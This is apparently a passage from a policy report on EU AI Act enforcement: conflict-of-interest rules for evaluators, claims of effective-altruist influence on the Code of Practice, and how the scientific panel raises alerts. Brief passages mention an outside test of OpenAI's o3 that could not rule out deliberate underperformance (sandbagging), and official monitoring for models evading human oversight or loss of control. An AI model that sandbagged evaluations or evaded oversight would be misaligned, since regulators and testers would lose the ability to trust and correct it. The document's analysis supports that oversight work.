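Companies may use this difference in court. In September 2024, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned the Commission in a letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, that AI providers would successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial. The letter cites *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, a March 2024 judgment in which a drug company won on this ground. The case involved the European Medicines Agency, so even a body with detailed rules can end up with experts whom a court considers compromised. An expert's tie to a competitor could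 cause as much trouble as a tie to the company under investigation, and a provider facing a large fine would have good reason to look for either.

The Council wanted a stricter approach to conflicts of interest than the AI Act takes. It argued that AI companies had invested so heavily in think tanks and universities that the Commission could not "actively manage" conflicts and should avoid them altogether. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The Council suggested that experts with conflicts could join the Advisory Forum instead. It did not expect a shortage of panel members, because the Commission and the member states fund excellent academics.

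### Why testers need the companies

The Council's confidence is justified for law, social science and much of computer science, but it is harder to share for testing the most capable models, because few people outside the companies that build them have done such testing and those companies control access to the models.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, examined OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. Uuk quotes METR's admission that the test was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning METR could not rule out that o3 had deliberately performed below its ability. METR also had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk adds that outside testers can usually only send a model questions and read its answers, not examine how it works inside.

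Testers who want more than this have to ask the company, which will normally require a contract with conditions on confidentiality and publication. A strict ban on contracts would therefore exclude people because of the work that qualifies them. The concern behind the ban is still real, because a company that grants access can refuse it next time.

No one outside the Commission can say how many experts the rules have kept off the panel, but the pool is small. The European think tank interface described the market for external evaluation as still at an early stage when it proposed that the Code require outside assessments unless a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final Code has a similar exception.

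To ease the shortage, Uuk proposes phasing in the rules on past ties for experts whom the Commission hires to evaluate models. The same approach would also suit the panel. Evaluators could have no current ties to any provider, including through research funding, computing access or advisory boards. Until 2 August 2028, past ties would not count against them, so engineers could move straight from a company to testing models for the Commission. After that date, a conflict with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. Ties from one to three years earlier would matter only if they were to the company whose model the expert was testing, and even then would not automatically exclude them. In both periods, evaluators would publish their interests and wait a year before joining a provider.

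The proposal gets expertise where it is scarce, but people who had just left the industry could carry out the Commission's first evaluations, which will set the pattern for later ones. Publishing their declarations and barring them from returning to the industry for a year would reduce the risk. Notably, a group that campaigns for strict oversight of AI companies is willing to accept this.

The AI Act may gradually make the choice easier. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, lets the European Commission require a provider to give evaluators access to a model's weights (its parameters) and to the computers it runs on. The Commission can ask for the same access the company's employees have, and require the company to switch off logs that would record the testing. The more often the Commission uses this power, the more experts will gain experience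 without needing a company's goodwill or permission.

### Rules for the people who test models

The July regulation also has its own independence test for the experts who evaluate models on the Commission's behalf. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider any evaluations the expert has already carried out for the Commission, but none of these factors automatically excludes an expert.

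Uuk had complained that the draft did not require these experts to declare their interests or specify when the Commission could end their appointment. The final version does both, but the Commission did not adopt his proposal that experts wait a year before joining a provider. Outside lawyers and technical experts who read the Commission's confidential file for a company under investigation must report any job they take with that company or its competitors in the following three years, but the regulation sets no such duty for the Commission's own evaluators.

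A provider can object to the expert testing its model, but must "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the legal criteria before the Commission may end the appointment on that ground. The high standard of proof makes sense, because a company could otherwise delay an evaluation by objecting to one expert after another. Campaign groups have no equivalent right to object.

The Commission can appoint panel members for this work directly, without the usual selection procedure. They must still pass the independence test, which could be awkward for members whose employers also test models for companies.

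The same difficulty affects evaluation organisations. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’*, reported in March 2025 that the network might give both the companies and the Commission a shortlist of qualified reviewers. If the Commission counted recent contracts as conflicts of interest, an organisation that tested a model for OpenAI in the spring could struggle to win work from the Commission in the autumn, even on another company's model. Evaluators would have to choose between working for companies and working for the Commission, and there may not be enough of them to serve both well.

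The AI Office is now working on standards for evaluators that the companies hire. In June 2026, it gave experts nine days to apply for a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). The call expressly excluded the rules for the scientific panel and for the Commission's own evaluators.

Experts from 19 organisations took part in the online workshop on 15 July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises the report that the Office published on 21 October. The Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the field of the risk they assess, such as biology or cybersecurity, have the skills to evaluate a model, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational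 influence.

Scores would let the Office treat independence as a matter of degree, which is realistic for evaluators hired by providers, since they cannot be strictly financially independent of the companies that pay them. A workable score might be based on how much of an evaluator's income comes from one company, or on whether that company can stop it from publishing unfavorable results. The participants suggested ways to score financial and management independence, and the summary includes both concerns and positive feedback.

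The Office chose the participants mainly for their experience of evaluating models or their writing on the subject, so some may have helped design the scores they will later receive. This would have been hard to avoid with so few qualified people. The Office described its report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

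## Did people linked to effective altruism steer the Code and its enforcement?

Several drafters and panel members have worked for organisations that study catastrophic risks from AI, a field that foundations close to effective altruism have funded heavily. The public evidence does not show that these ties decided which risks the Code covers, since the AI Act's wording and pressure from companies explain much of the list. It is too early to say much about enforcement, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026.

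### What effective altruists believe about AI

Effective altruism is a movement whose followers use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities.

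Part of the movement applies the same arithmetic to the distant future, a view called longtermism. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, explains that if an action has a 1% chance of deciding whether humanity survives, multiplying that chance by the number of people who might ever live gives a result that outweighs almost any benefit to people alive today. Anyone who accepts this calculation has a reason to put the risk of an AI catastrophe ahead of problems such as biased recruitment software.

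According to Forlini, many followers of effective altruism have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety. But people can fear an AI catastrophe without belonging to the movement. She cites a recent poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

### Who made the accusation?

Bertuzzi (2026) made this claim most directly in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, a commentary published on 25 March by MLex, a regulatory news service. He described a competition between effective altruism and "an AI ethics tradition focused on human rights" over which risks should come first. He wrote that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit "have effective altruism links" and that the movement's "catastrophe-focused risk agenda holds increasing sway". In the article's summary, he does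 not name the officials, say how many there are or define "links", which could mean anything from a donation pledge to a visit to a conference.

AlgorithmWatch had attacked longtermist ideas six months earlier. Loi and colleagues object mainly to the arithmetic. They argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe come from asking experts about events that have never happened, so multiplying them by trillions of future people gives a number that looks exact but is largely guesswork. The method also gives more weight to dangers with a short chain of causes. They think longtermists neglect a longer route to disaster, in which rights violations erode democracy and governments can no longer cooperate against larger threats, but they concede that proving this bias would take more research.

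Loi and colleagues take their example of political influence from the United States. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of a project by effective altruists, ran a fellowship that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues compare this to a foundation placing an adviser with an MEP who goes on to write the EU's AI law. They don't claim that this happened in Brussels, and they don't discuss the Code, its chairs or the AI Office.

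Criticism of the chairs published in 2025 was about matters other than effective altruism. Verfassungsblog complained that the experts coordinating the process included "some non-Europeans". Kroet (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl thought big technology companies had "weakened the rules around advanced AI". This is close to the opposite of Bertuzzi's accusation, since people who fear a catastrophe would want those rules to be strict.

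By September 2026 the effective altruism label was also being used in political attacks in the United States. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Forlini describes such attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before they lead to legislation. AlgorithmWatch and the Trump administration both oppose effective altruism, but AlgorithmWatch wants stricter rules on present harms, while the administration wants fewer rules altogether.

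### Did the experts and officials have such ties?

The evidence is strongest for the nine people who wrote the Safety and Security chapter. Six of them had worked on or warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The 13 drafters came from several fields, but the copyright lawyers among them did not lead the work on systemic risk.

Documents show more about three of the nine:

- Markus Anderljung's Washington fellowship was an adjunct post. Lawfare's *Markus Anderljung* lists him as head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford-based non-profit that works on the transition to advanced AI. He was also among the authors of a survey of 51 experts, published before the drafting began. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, reported overwhelming support for risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by third parties, all of which have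 counterparts in the Code.
- Marta Ziosi was one of eight authors of a brief on cooperation between the AI Office and Britain's AI institute, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking ahead*. It came out on 11 March 2025, the same day as the third draft of the Code. Two of her co-authors, Risto Uuk and Tekla Emborg, have worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had lobbied on the AI Act.
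- Matthias Samwald signed a public call for "red lines" on AI as co-chair of the Code. Its *Individual Signatories* also include staff of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

These documents show where the three worked, what they recommended and whom they wrote with, but none is a statement of belief in effective altruism. The experts in the survey came from AI companies, universities and civil society, so support for testing models extended well beyond effective altruism.

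The other kind of evidence is funding. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, a figure from a 2023 overview on the online forum LessWrong. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that many safety groups near San Francisco had "formal or informal" connections to Open Philanthropy, and that he thought FAR.AI had received money from it too. He knew the field, having sat on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell when Open Philanthropy grew out of it. But he made the remark in passing, and a grant to an organisation doesn't show what its employees think.

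The rights groups also depend on foundations, but they have far less to spend. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *About us*, the Fund has pooled money from 20 foundations and awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to organisations in 27 countries. Its 2023 review, *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe*, described the groups working on AI as small and "financially precarious", and many of its grantees expected to cut back or stop this work if the grants ended. The gap is large, although the two sums aren't directly comparable because one paid for research and the other paid for advocacy as well.

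This money probably had more effect on the supply of experts than on what anyone believed. Foundations paid people to study dangerous capabilities before European regulators needed such knowledge, and the Commission then had few other places to find it. In the AI Office's first months, Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* urged the office to hire people with experience of the most advanced models, noting that it still had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser. Recruiting from a specialised field is reasonable, but people tend to notice first the dangers they have spent years studying, and this can influence a text without anyone coordinating it.

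The scientific panel drew partly on the same field. A LessWrong post, *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, advertised the panel as what "many in this community" had been asking for. CAIS researcher Mantas Mazeika has a seat, and CAIS wrote that the panel's mandate "sits squarely within" CAIS's mission of turning safety research into governance. However, CAIS can't instruct him, and the panel's ten ELLIS members come from a more general research network.

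The best public figures on the AI Office's staff come from Virkkunen's answer to a Polish MEP. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the safety unit has more than 40 of the Office's 140 or so staff, and most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The MEP had asked about technical capacity, and a cybersecurity engineer can also be an effective altruist, so the answer doesn't refute Bertuzzi. But it does make the movement less likely to have been the unit's main source of recruits.

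### Does the Code's list of risks reflect those ties?

The Code's four named risks do look like a list that people worried about catastrophe would write. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) find that they are "largely, though not exclusively" traditional AI safety concerns. Fundamental rights are almost absent, apart from some overlap with harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will draw much attention to discrimination.

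The same 13 drafters put large-scale discrimination on the mandatory list in November 2024 and took it off four months later. Their backgrounds had not changed, so those alone can't explain the removal. They might help explain why loss of control stayed on the list when other risks did not.

Some drafters had also treated rights as part of AI safety in other work. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) complained that the third draft departed from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which accepts that general-purpose models pose risks to fundamental rights. Privitera was that report's lead writer, and if his views had determined the list, discrimination would probably have stayed on it.

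The drafters' best defence is Recital 110 in the Act's preamble, which mentions problems controlling models that don't follow human intent, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and offensive cyber capabilities. The drafters could have taken these concerns from the Act rather than from effective altruism. But the recital also mentions harmful bias and discrimination, and the Act's negotiators relied on it in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025). The recital justifies including loss of control but not leaving out discrimination.

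That reason, if there is one, lies in the drafters' narrow reading of systemic risk, under which a risk is systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in older ones. Hacker and colleagues, who criticize the Code, would prefer a broader reading, under which any serious harm from a widely used model could count. But they conclude that the narrow reading prevails, partly because the AI Office adopted it in its guidelines. They blame the Act for this "conceptual error", and so trace much of the Code's narrowness to the legislators.

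The Code's list of risks probably also came from the companies' own practice. Campos recalls that developers had been "cherry picking" from a familiar set of risks, with some testing for persuasion and others for cyberattacks. The Code made that set a minimum for everyone, so the chairs were largely collecting existing practice. Effective altruism could still have had some influence, because some of its followers worked at those companies.

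The movement's allies may well have already influenced the Act. NEWS.am, reporting on a Politico investigation, described the Future of Life Institute as linked to "a controversial ideology popular among tech billionaires" and effective in lobbying on some of the Act's most disputed parts, where Google and Microsoft lost. Some people worried that the institute distracted attention from more pressing issues. But every side can lobby elected politicians, and the Parliament and the member states then voted on the result, so a complaint about this influence is weaker than the claim that appointed experts covertly put their own priorities into the Code.

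Not everyone who wanted strict safety rules liked the final Code. The drafters had eased the rules on outside evaluators and safety reports. The Future Society criticised the final text, while Campos welcomed it. Companies often got their way where they objected most strongly to the cost of safety measures.

### Do those ties now shape enforcement?

The Commission's hiring and its scientific panel's discussions give some support to Bertuzzi's claim about "increasing sway". The day after his article, The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reported that the Commission had quietly hired outside specialists, including the testing organisation METR, to help it spot signs that models are evading human oversight. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor models, and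 AI systems that improve themselves.

METR's head, Beth Barnes, told a podcast that AI catastrophe might be the highest mortality risk for a young, healthy person in the next few years. Her argument doesn't depend on longtermist calculations. "Even if you only care about current humans", she said, a 1% chance of an AI takeover is too high. With a world population of about eight billion, that would be an expected loss of 80 million lives. AlgorithmWatch's objection to guessed probabilities still applies. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in The Irish Times, found that some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible and others do not.

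A regulator can look into loss of control without settling that disagreement. The Code requires providers to assess the risk, and by October the panel had incidents to discuss. The concern has also spread to people who approach AI through ethics. In November 2026, the Commission's independent Ethics Advice Mechanism published *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, on "governing for safety, security and human agency".

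Senior politicians seem much less affected. Digi24's *Avertismentele privind riscul ca inteligența artificială să „ne ucidă pe toți”* reports that the reaction in Brussels was calm when an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU already had a legal framework for the risks of advanced models, and McNamara said that the Act existed for exactly this scenario. mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն միշտ էլ ելք է գտել դժվարին իրավիճակներից* (2026) reports that EU leaders finally discussed AI at a summit in Dublin in November, four years after the launch of ChatGPT. On his way in, Latvian prime minister Andris Kulbergs said there were much more important matters.

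The Future of Life Institute, the institute critics mention most often, did not get everything it wanted from the panel's rules either. Its *Feedback on scientific panel of experts* argued for more room for experts from outside Europe. It also opposed filling vacancies from a reserve list, which the institute thought would keep out newer expertise. The Commission kept the list and reserved four-fifths of the seats for Europeans.

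Some effective altruists were unsure whether EU policy was worth the effort. *EU's importance for AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that Europe's influence would shrink if AI advanced very quickly, because its rules would no longer spread to other countries.

The AI Office has also worked on other subjects. At the July 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, its officials pressed companies to publish how their crawlers treat opt-outs, a concern of publishers and artists. The Code obliges signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights, so a clearer test will come when a provider's safety report sets discrimination aside without a convincing explanation. If the Office accepts such omissions while questioning every omission on loss of control, that will support Bertuzzi's claim in a way that job histories and grants can't.

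## What happens when the scientific panel raises an alert?

The AI Office has two weeks after a qualified alert to decide whether to act. A qualified alert is a reasoned warning about a general-purpose model, and at least 31 of the panel's 60 members must vote for it. It can lead to tests of the model, demands for documents and even the model's removal from the EU market. The Office can also close the alert without giving the panel a reason. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 90*, the panel's power to send alerts took effect on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission's enforcement powers began.

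### What can the panel warn about?

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to raise an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk.

To raise an alert about a risk, the panel has to identify a specific model and a specific danger. Evidence that one model helps untrained people attack hospital networks across Europe would probably be enough, but research showing that models in general are getting better at deceiving their testers would not. The loss-of-control incidents that the panel discussed in October 2026 could also qualify if members can connect them to a specific model.

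An alert about classification concerns a model that belongs in the top tier but hasn't been placed there. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires providers to report such models themselves within two weeks of the day a model meets the condition, or the day they learn that it will. But a company might underestimate its training compute or withhold the figure. It might also build a model that stays below the threshold of 10^25 operations and still matches the best models on tests. The underlying condition in the European Commission's *Article 51* is "high impact capabilities", which evaluators measure with tools such as benchmarks, so panel members could base an alert on test results alone.

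Suspicion is a low standard of proof, which makes sense for a body that can't question a company or search its records. The panel points the Office to a possible problem, and the Office has to establish whether it is real.

### How does the panel decide?

An alert must give the provider's point of contact, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons. The panel can add whatever else it considers relevant, including information that members gathered on their own initiative. Article 90 does not require any particular kind of evidence, so members could rely on published research, their own tests or an insider's account.

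Under the European Commission's 2025 regulation on the panel's procedures, any member can start preparing an alert at any time. Sending it requires a simple majority of all the panel's members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. On a plain reading, if the conflict-of-interest rules kept ten of the 60 members out of a vote, 31 of the other 50, or 62%, would still have to vote in favour. The Commission justified the majority rule by citing an alert's possible consequences for the provider.

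The panel can set more specific procedures for alerts in its rules of procedure. It adopts these rules by simple majority, but only if its secretariat proposes them and agrees to them. AI Office officials help run the secretariat, so the office that receives the alerts has a say in how the panel votes on them. The rules must also cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. This could make it much easier to approve an alert in August, for instance, but a company could argue that silence is not a majority decision.

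The panel sends the alert through a secure interface provided by the Office. It can use the same interface to correct, change or withdraw an alert, for example if the provider fixes the problem.

### What does the AI Office do in its two weeks?

The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete alert whether to launch any of the measures in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, though carrying them out can take much longer. If it decides against all of them, it closes the alert.

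Recital 163, in the AI Act's preamble, describes alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But under Article 90, the European Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, and a preamble can't create a duty to act that the article leaves out.

The Office must inform the AI Board before launching a measure and consult it before an evaluation. National governments therefore hear about a case early, but they have no veto. The panel's secretariat then consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures, so the panel keeps some influence over a case it has started.

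Two weeks is fast by the standards of the AI Act. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Office has up to four months to respond when a national authority asks it to look into an AI system the Office supervises.

### What can the Commission demand from a provider?

The Commission's powers range from questions to a recall, and each has its own conditions.

| Measure | What it involves | Condition |
|---|---|---|
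| Request for information (Article 91) | The provider hands over its technical documentation or other information | The Commission needs it to assess compliance, or the panel needs it for its tasks |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The Office or its experts test the model, with access that can include source code | Earlier information was not enough to assess compliance, or the Office is investigating the systemic risks of a top-tier model |
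| Compliance measures (Article 93) | The provider corrects breaches of duties such as documentation and copyright policy | Necessary and appropriate |
| Mitigation (Article 93) | The provider reduces the risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The provider limits the supply of the model or takes it off the market | Necessary and appropriate |
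| Interim measures (July 2026 regulation) | The provider must act before the Commission has finished its case | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act |

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a provider must supply the information the European Commission requests, and each request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

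An alert about a concrete risk is the only trigger named in *Article 92* for a European Commission evaluation of systemic risks, although the article allows others. The Commission can't order mitigation without an evaluation, so a company that disputes the danger can insist that the Commission test the model first.

Article 93 of the AI Act does not set the same condition for a withdrawal or recall as for a mitigation order, which is odd because withdrawals and recalls are much harsher. EU law generally requires the Commission to act proportionately, so a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for mitigation.

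Many cases may never get that far, because the Office can start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before each of these steps. If the provider of a top-tier model offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The company avoids an order, and the Office avoids a long dispute. A busy office might accept a weak offer to save time, but the rapporteur and contributors would know why the panel had raised the alert and could advise against accepting it.

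The European Commission's quickest tool is to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this in urgent cases under a regulation that it adopted in July 2026 and that took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It must first find that the provider appears to have broken the Act. Top-tier providers have to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a serious danger will often point to a breach. Other providers mainly have duties on documentation and copyright. They could have a dangerous model without breaking any rule that would justify an interim order, unless the Commission moved the model into the top tier.

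For some products, the Omnibus also gives the Office powers that it lacks over the models themselves. If a company builds a chatbot on its own model, officials can in most cases enter its business premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. An alert concerns a model, but the Office could presumably use the facts in it to investigate the chatbot as well.

### How can an alert move a model into the top tier?

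The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider then takes on the additional duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

A provider must wait six months after designation before it can ask the Commission to reassess the model, and it must give detailed new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. The Commission must publish a list of top-tier models, so customers and competitors can learn of the designation even if they never hear about the alert.

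Article 52 has a drafting flaw. It provides for designation following an alert about a concrete risk, but omits alerts about classification, even though their purpose is to flag that a model belongs in the top tier. The practical effect is small, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative after reading any kind of alert. It can also designate a model that it "becomes aware of" when the provider has failed to report it. Still, the panel would be wise to include both grounds in the same alert where it can, to leave the company less room for a legal challenge.

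Article 91 has a similar mistake. It refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but that paragraph covers who can be a member, and the tasks are in Article 68(3). The 2025 regulation cites the right paragraph. Lawmakers corrected neither mistake when they amended the Act in July 2026.

### How does the panel get company documents?

The panel cannot demand anything from a company, but it can ask the Commission to demand documents through a procedure separate from the alert. These documents may help members decide whether an alert is justified, or help with another task, such as advising on a model's classification.

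The task's rapporteur must make the request, and at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must authorise it. She must show that she can't carry out the task without the information and that she isn't asking for more than she needs. This is hard because she has to specify the amount and type of material without having seen it. The Code makes this easier when the company has signed its safety chapter, because it sets out which documents signatories must keep. The rapporteur can then ask for a particular safety report instead of everything the company knows about cyberattacks.

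The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the request to the company and sets the deadline for a reply. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. It must also report regularly to the Board on the requests it has received and its decisions.

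Only the rapporteur and the contributors can see the documents, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first declare in writing that she will use them only for the stated purpose and describe how she will keep them confidential. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

The procedure covers documents that the Commission requests for the panel. The 2025 regulation has no express rule on documents the Office already holds, such as the safety reports signatories send it when they release a top-tier model. The Office appears free to share these with a rapporteur, who would be bound by confidentiality, but the panel has no explicit right to see them.

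### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, and releases it as an ordinary general-purpose model. A panel member who works on cybersecurity finds that the model can break into software used by hospitals in most EU countries. She suspects the company found this in its own tests, and she wants the test records before the panel votes.

Day 0 is a Monday. Where the rules set no time limit, the table assumes that everyone works reasonably quickly.

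| Day | Event | Time limit in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The member tells the panel and asks to work on an alert | None |
| 7 | The Commission consults the chair and appoints her rapporteur, with two contributors | None |
| 14 | Twenty members back a request for the test records, and she sends it to the Office | None |
| 28 | The Office finds the request necessary and proportionate | Two weeks |
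| 35 | The Commission sends the request to the company | None |
| 56 | The company hands over the records | Set by the Commission, here three weeks |
| 70 | The rapporteur and contributors finish the draft alert | None |
| 77 | Thirty-one members vote for the alert, and the panel sends it | None |
| 87 | The Office asks for a missing detail | Any time before it decides |
| 94 | The rapporteur supplies it, and the alert is complete | None |
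| 108 | The Office decides to act and informs the Board | Two weeks from the complete alert |

The process takes more than 15 weeks, and the rules set deadlines only for the Office's two decisions. If the member had relied on her own tests and the panel had voted within a week, the Office would have had to decide by day 21, provided it had no questions. The records may make the alert more convincing, but getting them adds almost three months in this example. Members would often do better to send the alert first and let the Commission obtain the documents afterwards.

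The Commission's request must state its purpose, so the company also learns on day 35 why the Commission wants the information. It then has six weeks before the panel votes. It may use that time to repair the model, which would be a good outcome, or to prepare its defence.

After day 108, the Commission would probably first designate the model as top-tier, because the model is below the threshold and an evaluation of systemic risks can only cover top-tier models. It could then test the model, hold a structured dialogue, or order mitigation if the tests confirmed the danger. Articles 52 and 91 to 93 set no deadline for any of these steps.

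### Where can an alert fail?

The most obvious weakness is that the Office can delay its decision by asking for more information. It can do this at any time before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel answers. In the example, a question on the tenth day extended a two-week procedure to a month. The regulation does not limit the number of questions, so an overworked Office could keep an alert open for months by asking repeatedly. Many of these questions would be justified, because an alert based on suspicion will have gaps. But a limit of one round of questions would let the Office fill those gaps without repeated delays.

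It is also unclear who should answer. The regulation gives the job to "the requesting member", although the whole panel votes on an alert. It does not specify whether the panel must vote again if the answer changes the case against the company.

The Office's freedom to close an alert is harder to fix. The Office has to defend its decisions in court, may already be investigating the same problem, and has few specialists. These are good reasons to let it choose its cases, but they don't justify letting it withhold its reasons. The Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents or a national authority's request for the panel's help. Under the Omnibus, it must also give a national authority its reasons if it doesn't use its powers after being asked to look into an AI system. Only the panel's alerts, which need the support of 31 experts, have no such rule.

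The Board may never hear about a closed alert either. The Office must inform the Board before using its powers, but closing an alert doesn't involve using them. The Office's duty to report regularly to the Board covers requests for documents, not alerts. A government could therefore learn that the Office had refused a rapporteur some test records, but not that it had dismissed a warning about the same model. The panel can send a new alert with better evidence, since the regulation doesn't forbid it.

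The panel's dependence on officials for evidence may matter more than any of this. Members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, but only a rapporteur can request company documents, and the Commission decides whether to appoint one after consulting the chair. The regulation refers in one place to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat instead, but Commission staff control the appointment in both versions. Officials who doubted a member's suspicion could leave her without a rapporteur's powers, and she would have to persuade 30 colleagues with public evidence alone.

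Even if a request succeeds, at most three people can read the documents, but 31 must vote for the alert. At least 28 of them would have to rely on what the rapporteur and contributors told them, which the confidentiality rules may limit to a summary. Companies understandably want to limit who sees their test results. But the other members are also bound by confidentiality, so the Office could let them read the key passages in a secure setting before the vote. This would probably require a change to the regulation.

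Members can also gather evidence without using the Commission's powers, for example by holding a hearing with independent testers or hospital security staff. The secretariat must publish who took part and what they concluded. Publication suits a hearing on a general theme, but if the hearing were about one company's model, it would warn the company that the panel was looking at it.

An alert about a model released before August 2025 may come too early to have much effect because, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, the Office gets its full powers over these models only in August 2027. Until then, the Office could raise the matter with the provider but may not be able to compel it to do anything.

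### Would the public find out?

The secretariat may not have to publish alerts. It must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations" unless this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. An alert could count as an opinion given in carrying out a task, since alerting the Office is one of the panel's tasks under Article 68. But the 2025 regulation uses "qualified alert" as a separate term throughout and requires a secure channel for it. Officials could reasonably conclude that the publication duty does not cover alerts, and even if it did, they could use the exceptions to withhold much of the content.

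The Office has good reasons not to publish an alert at once. The alert may describe a weakness that criminals could exploit before the provider fixes it. It may also be wrong, and a company could lose customers over a suspicion that the Office dismisses two weeks later. These reasons weaken once a case is over. Each year, the Office could publish how many alerts it received and how many it closed. This would reveal no company's secrets and would let outsiders judge whether the Office takes the panel seriously.

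A provider facing a fine can read the documents that the Commission cites in its preliminary findings, with trade secrets removed, and has at least 21 days to reply. It has no general right to see the panel's internal documents and correspondence, so panel members can express doubts about a model in writing without expecting the company's lawyers to quote them. But the July 2026 regulation allows the Commission to disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach.

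Panel members who disagree with the Office cannot reveal confidential information they learned through their work on the panel. This doesn't stop them from publishing their own research on a model, but it may stop them from saying that the panel sent an alert about it.

### The panel's other work, and who pays for it

Most of the panel's work is likely to be more routine than raising alerts. According to *Article 68*, it also helps the AI Office develop methods and benchmarks for evaluating models, design tools and templates, and classify models and systems. This work may affect enforcement more than alerts do, because a benchmark the Office adopts can affect how it judges every top-tier model. The article's list of tasks begins with "in particular", so the Office can ask for advice on other questions too.

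The panel can also support national authorities. If a Polish authority suspects that a recruitment program discriminates against women, it may need help telling whether the fault lies in the program or the model behind it. The authority has to explain why it needs the panel and can ask only for help with its work under the AI Act. The Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

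The Office must consider how much capacity the panel has and whether experts are available to all member states. If all 27 member states asked for help at the same time, with three experts per request, they would need 81 experts, more than the whole panel, unless some members took on several cases. The experts can also assist when authorities from several countries investigate a system together. They can advise the Office when one country acts against an AI system and the Commission has to settle a dispute over whether the action was justified.

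The Omnibus allows the EU to charge member states for this help at the same rate that the Commission pays the experts. This is reasonable for a large country with a difficult case, but it could discourage smaller countries from asking, and their authorities probably need outside expertise most.

The experts receive fees only for tasks that the AI Office requests. The Commission promised "adequate" pay under its usual rules but gave no rate in the regulation, and it reimburses travel and some living expenses only within its annual budget. A member who investigates a model without being asked would probably start to earn a fee only if the Office acted on the panel's alert and appointed her to advise on the measures.

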